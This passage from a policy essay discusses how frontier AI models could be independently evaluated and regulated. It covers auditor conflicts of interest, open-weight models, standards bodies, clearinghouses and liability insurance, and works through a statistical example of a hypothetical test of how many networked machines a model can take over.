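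Hadfield and Clark rely more on the government to check results. They acknowledge that private regulators might collude with their clients, and they cite the credit-rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings about weak or absent government oversight. They suggest that officials could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and that the regulators would report one another for cheating. This would work better in a large industry than among the roughly five frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators.

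Weil adds that a government able to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgments would have much less need to hire them. That goes a little too far, since an agency with twenty good engineers could repeat a sample of the tests even if it could not run them all. The harder problem is that disasters are rare. Officials can count car crashes and compare regulators after a year, but ten years without a biological attack would look the same whether a red-teaming company had been excellent or useless. The licensing group would therefore have to judge the company's methods, the task for which it depends most on the experts it is supposed to check.

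### Money, jobs and access

Verifiers can depend on developers even if developers do not pay them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that has published conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies. He found that people had moved between the evaluators, OpenAI and the charities that fund AI safety work. For example, Rajiv Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Both organisations now assess OpenAI's models.

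The Forum has its own independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the company they are testing owns them, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them, and it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His last complaint, that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to write gentler reports, is the hardest to fix by disclosure because the incentive exists even if nobody involved owns a share.

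These ties don't prove that any evaluator has softened a finding. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. One group of critics fears that the evaluators are too close to the companies, and another, with quite different politics, fears that they are too committed to a cause. Few evaluators are likely to have a history that satisfies both groups.

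Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that would stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people moving between the industry and auditing. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In such a small field, waiting periods keep out some of the few people who know how to do the tests. None of these measures removes auditors' fear of losing access, but a legal right of entry would, provided the developer could not choose who used it.

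### Smaller companies and open models

A strict standard can protect the public and also shield the largest companies from competition. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that powerful firms have sometimes argued for complex standards because complexity makes it harder for competitors to enter. If a test costs $5 million to run regardless of the developer's size, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 10% for one earning $50 million.

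Laws can exempt small developers, as SB 53 largely does, but an exemption based on revenue is hard to justify when a small company's model is as dangerous as a large one's. A public laboratory could instead run the test for small developers at a reduced price, which would keep the same limit for everyone.

Developers of open-weight models publish the model's internal numbers, so anyone can run or alter it, and the developer usually can't see how people use it. A standard that required developers to monitor every user would therefore exclude open-weight models, however harmless. Ball suggests that open-weight developers could have their own private body with suitable standards. This would avoid a requirement they can't meet, but a body with only open-weight developers as clients would be under pressure to write easy tests.

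It would be fairer to base the limit on what the model can do. Publishing the weights of a model that takes over twenty machines in the hypothetical fifty-machine test does not make it less dangerous, so its developer has no grounds for a looser limit. If a model takes over none, there is little reason to require monitoring for that hazard. Open models would still fail more often where a closed model could rely on safeguards that outsiders can't remove. That difference reflects a real risk, but it would also benefit large closed developers, much as a sincere worry about plastic could have benefited the makers of steel conduit.

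### Tests without an agreement

Abdu and Jacobs, who study information policy at the University of Michigan, think companies and governments increasingly treat evaluations as if they were standards. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised body. In most industries, people first agree on a standard and then use an evaluation to check whether a product meets it. In AI, a company or research group often publishes an evaluation first, and others start treating it as the standard although nobody has agreed on what it should measure.

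This matters for recognition because a developer can choose from many evaluations and publicise the ones that suit it. A test for "fairness" or "safety" also contains a decision about whose harm counts, even when the choice of test looks technical. Abdu and Jacobs argue that expertise in building AI does not qualify someone to make that decision alone. They want policymakers to settle standards before evaluations and to give affected people and the public interest a place in both.

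One reply is that agreement takes too long. JTC 21, the European committee on AI, has worked for years and has only one standard with legal effect. Abdu and Jacobs also recognise that ordinary standards bodies have often served industry, and that some private consortia have skipped wide consultation to move faster. They don't think making evaluations more like standards would remove the politics, but it would at least let other people answer some of the arguments.

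Supporters of private governance accept part of this criticism. Hadfield and Clark warn of a "democratic deficit" when industry bodies make value judgments, and they propose that government set the outcomes. Fathom agrees in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that a private body "speaks for its members" and that only government can set mandatory minimum requirements for everyone.

The disagreement is about whether outcomes and methods are easy to separate. The number of attempts in the fifty-machine test seems like a method, but it can decide whether a model passes, and so can the definition of "high confidence". A government that wants to keep the value judgments public must therefore approve some of the methods too.

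A law can also fail by covering too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A narrow audit can still produce an impressive certificate, and the Center warns that a badly designed assessment system might protect AI companies more than people.

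### The proposed remedies

In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, who include former chief AI specialists of the National Security Agency and NIST. The paper responded to plans for a developer-funded body, modelled on the brokers' regulator FINRA, that would test models for up to thirty days before release. It proposed separating the work into three parts. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without any money from AI companies. Industry could pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons. Evaluation would be a third, separate function.

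This would stop developers from threatening to withdraw money over a limit they disliked. But enough neutral money may be hard to find. A compulsory levy like the one that funds American accounting standards would still come from the companies, and some charities that might pay have donors with investments in AI. Industry-funded equipment is not entirely neutral either, because whoever builds the simulated networks helps decide which attacks they can detect, just as the design of a smoking machine affected how much tar it measured.

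In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. Because developers couldn't choose their auditors, an auditor couldn't win more work by being lenient. This is the simplest answer to Weil's objection, and it doesn't require a new insurance market. The main weakness is the opt-in fee, since a developer that disliked its auditors could leave unless doing so brought legal penalties or lost it customers. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose the clearinghouse partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, but a federal clearinghouse would face some of the same political pressure.

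Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. Insurers would have a reason to judge risk accurately, because they would pay claims if they underestimated it and lose customers if they overestimated it. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, inspect the developer throughout the year and refuse to continue the policy unless the developer fixed a problem. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil would also give developers no immunity, while Ball thinks liability for misuse is a poor way to govern a technology that people can use for almost anything.

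Ball compares AI developers with telephone and electricity companies, which are rarely liable for crimes their customers commit. He also points out that juries know little about AI and that one bad ruling could disrupt the industry. The comparison fits open-weight models fairly well, but is weaker for models that run on the developer's own computers. There the developer can see a request and refuse it, while an electricity company can't tell what its customers are using the power for.

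Weil admits that under the insurance plan, premiums would be too low for catastrophic risks. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. But an insurer that can lose at most $10 billion before going bankrupt has an expected loss of only $10 million, so it will charge about a hundredth of what the risk would justify. Weil suggests sharing the cost of a catastrophe among all frontier developers, as American nuclear operators do, along with a government backstop and damages for near misses. He would also keep public oversight of the extreme risks. This oversight would require officials who understand AI, although the plan was attractive partly because government would need few of them.

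Insurers may struggle even with ordinary risks. According to the Institute for Law and AI, insurers covering cyberattacks lacked good data because companies kept many incidents secret. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS says the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature, and insurers still didn't build a way to verify their customers' precautions. Insurers also can't see which AI models their customers use or how those customers control them. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, charging more where they were unsure. A legal duty to disclose incidents and test results would help insurers more than waiting for the market to develop.

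*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and share safety research. Because members would lose money through each other's carelessness, they would have more reason to object to a lax limit than members of an ordinary trade body. But they would still be judging themselves, and a hospital could be harmed in ways that never led to a successful claim. Dattani's connections also illustrate Bak-Coleman's point, because besides sitting on METR's board he was affiliated with the AI Underwriting Company when *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January.

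The last option is for government to write the standard itself. It would have the clearest authority to decide how much danger the public should accept, and there would be no question of whether a private committee represented anyone but itself. Hadfield and Clark doubt that officials could keep up with the technology or invent good testing methods. They may be right about methods, but officials could set the limit for a test that someone else invented.

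A government could combine these remedies by setting the limits itself, paying an independent body to write the tests, using a clearinghouse to assign auditors, and requiring insurance so that developers can pay for the harm they cause. That would be an elaborate system for about five companies. If a legislature could adopt only part of it, government-set limits and neutrally assigned auditors would address the most direct conflicts of interest.

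### A model that narrowly fails

Suppose a private body adopts the fifty-machine test with the limits used earlier, an average of no more than five machines over 40 networks and a 95% upper bound below five. A developer's new model averages 4.6. Its results vary between networks with a standard deviation of 2.8 machines, so the upper bound is

4.6 + 1.65 × 2.8 ÷ √40 ≈ 5.3

The model fails even though its average is within the limit. The developer complains that the test is too strict, and the body proposes raising the limit to six.

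More testing might settle the matter without any change to the limit. If the model were tested on about 135 networks and the average and variation stayed the same, the upper bound would fall just below five and the model would pass. If its true average were higher than five, the extra tests would probably show that. One developer's narrow failure doesn't justify raising the limit. That would require evidence, for example, that companies' defences have improved so much that a model averaging six can no longer do serious damage.

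| | Industry-only body | Supervised private body | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The members or their committee | The body proposes, and an agency approves, rejects or rewrites | The agency |
| Evidence | Whatever the developer and other members supply | The body's full results, public comments and the agency's own tests | The agency's tests, the developer's data and public comments |
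| Appeal | To the body's own board | To a court, against the agency's decision | To a court, against the agency's decision |
| Limit in the meantime | Whatever the members agree | Five | Five |

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability that suits this case. The test requires that other people can see what the decision-maker did, and that a competent body can demand reasons and impose consequences.

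An industry-only body could easily fail all three parts. Its members might expect their next models to average between five and six, and so favour a higher limit. A rival whose model averages three might object, since the old limit gives it an advantage, but it might also stay quiet because it wants a favour next year. The hospital whose network the model could attack would have no right to the results or to a hearing unless the body chose to give it one. If someone appealed, the board might consider only whether the committee had followed its rules, as happened with Indian Head's appeal.

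Under a supervised body, hospitals, outside researchers and the developer's rivals could comment before the change took effect. The agency could reject the new limit and order tests on another 95 networks, counting all 135 results so that the developer couldn't discard the bad ones. A court could then review whether the agency had considered the evidence and given adequate reasons, though it would not normally choose between five and six itself. The hospital might have trouble getting that review, because an American court would first require it to show how the change threatened it in particular. This process also depends on the agency having its own engineers.

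A public agency would have no members who gained from the higher limit. The developer could still lobby the agency's political superiors, and if they wanted the model released, no private committee would be there to object in public. The agency might also take a year to consider the request. That delay would do little harm, since the stricter limit would stay in force and the developer could ask for more testing. Delay would do much more harm if researchers had found that five was too high.

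Whoever decides, it would help if a relaxed limit applied only to models first tested after the change. The developer would then gain little from arguing for a higher limit to get this model passed, and would have a good reason to pay for the extra 95 networks. But the developer might make a small change to the model, give it a new version number and submit it again under the limit of six, so the rule would also need to define what counts as a new model.
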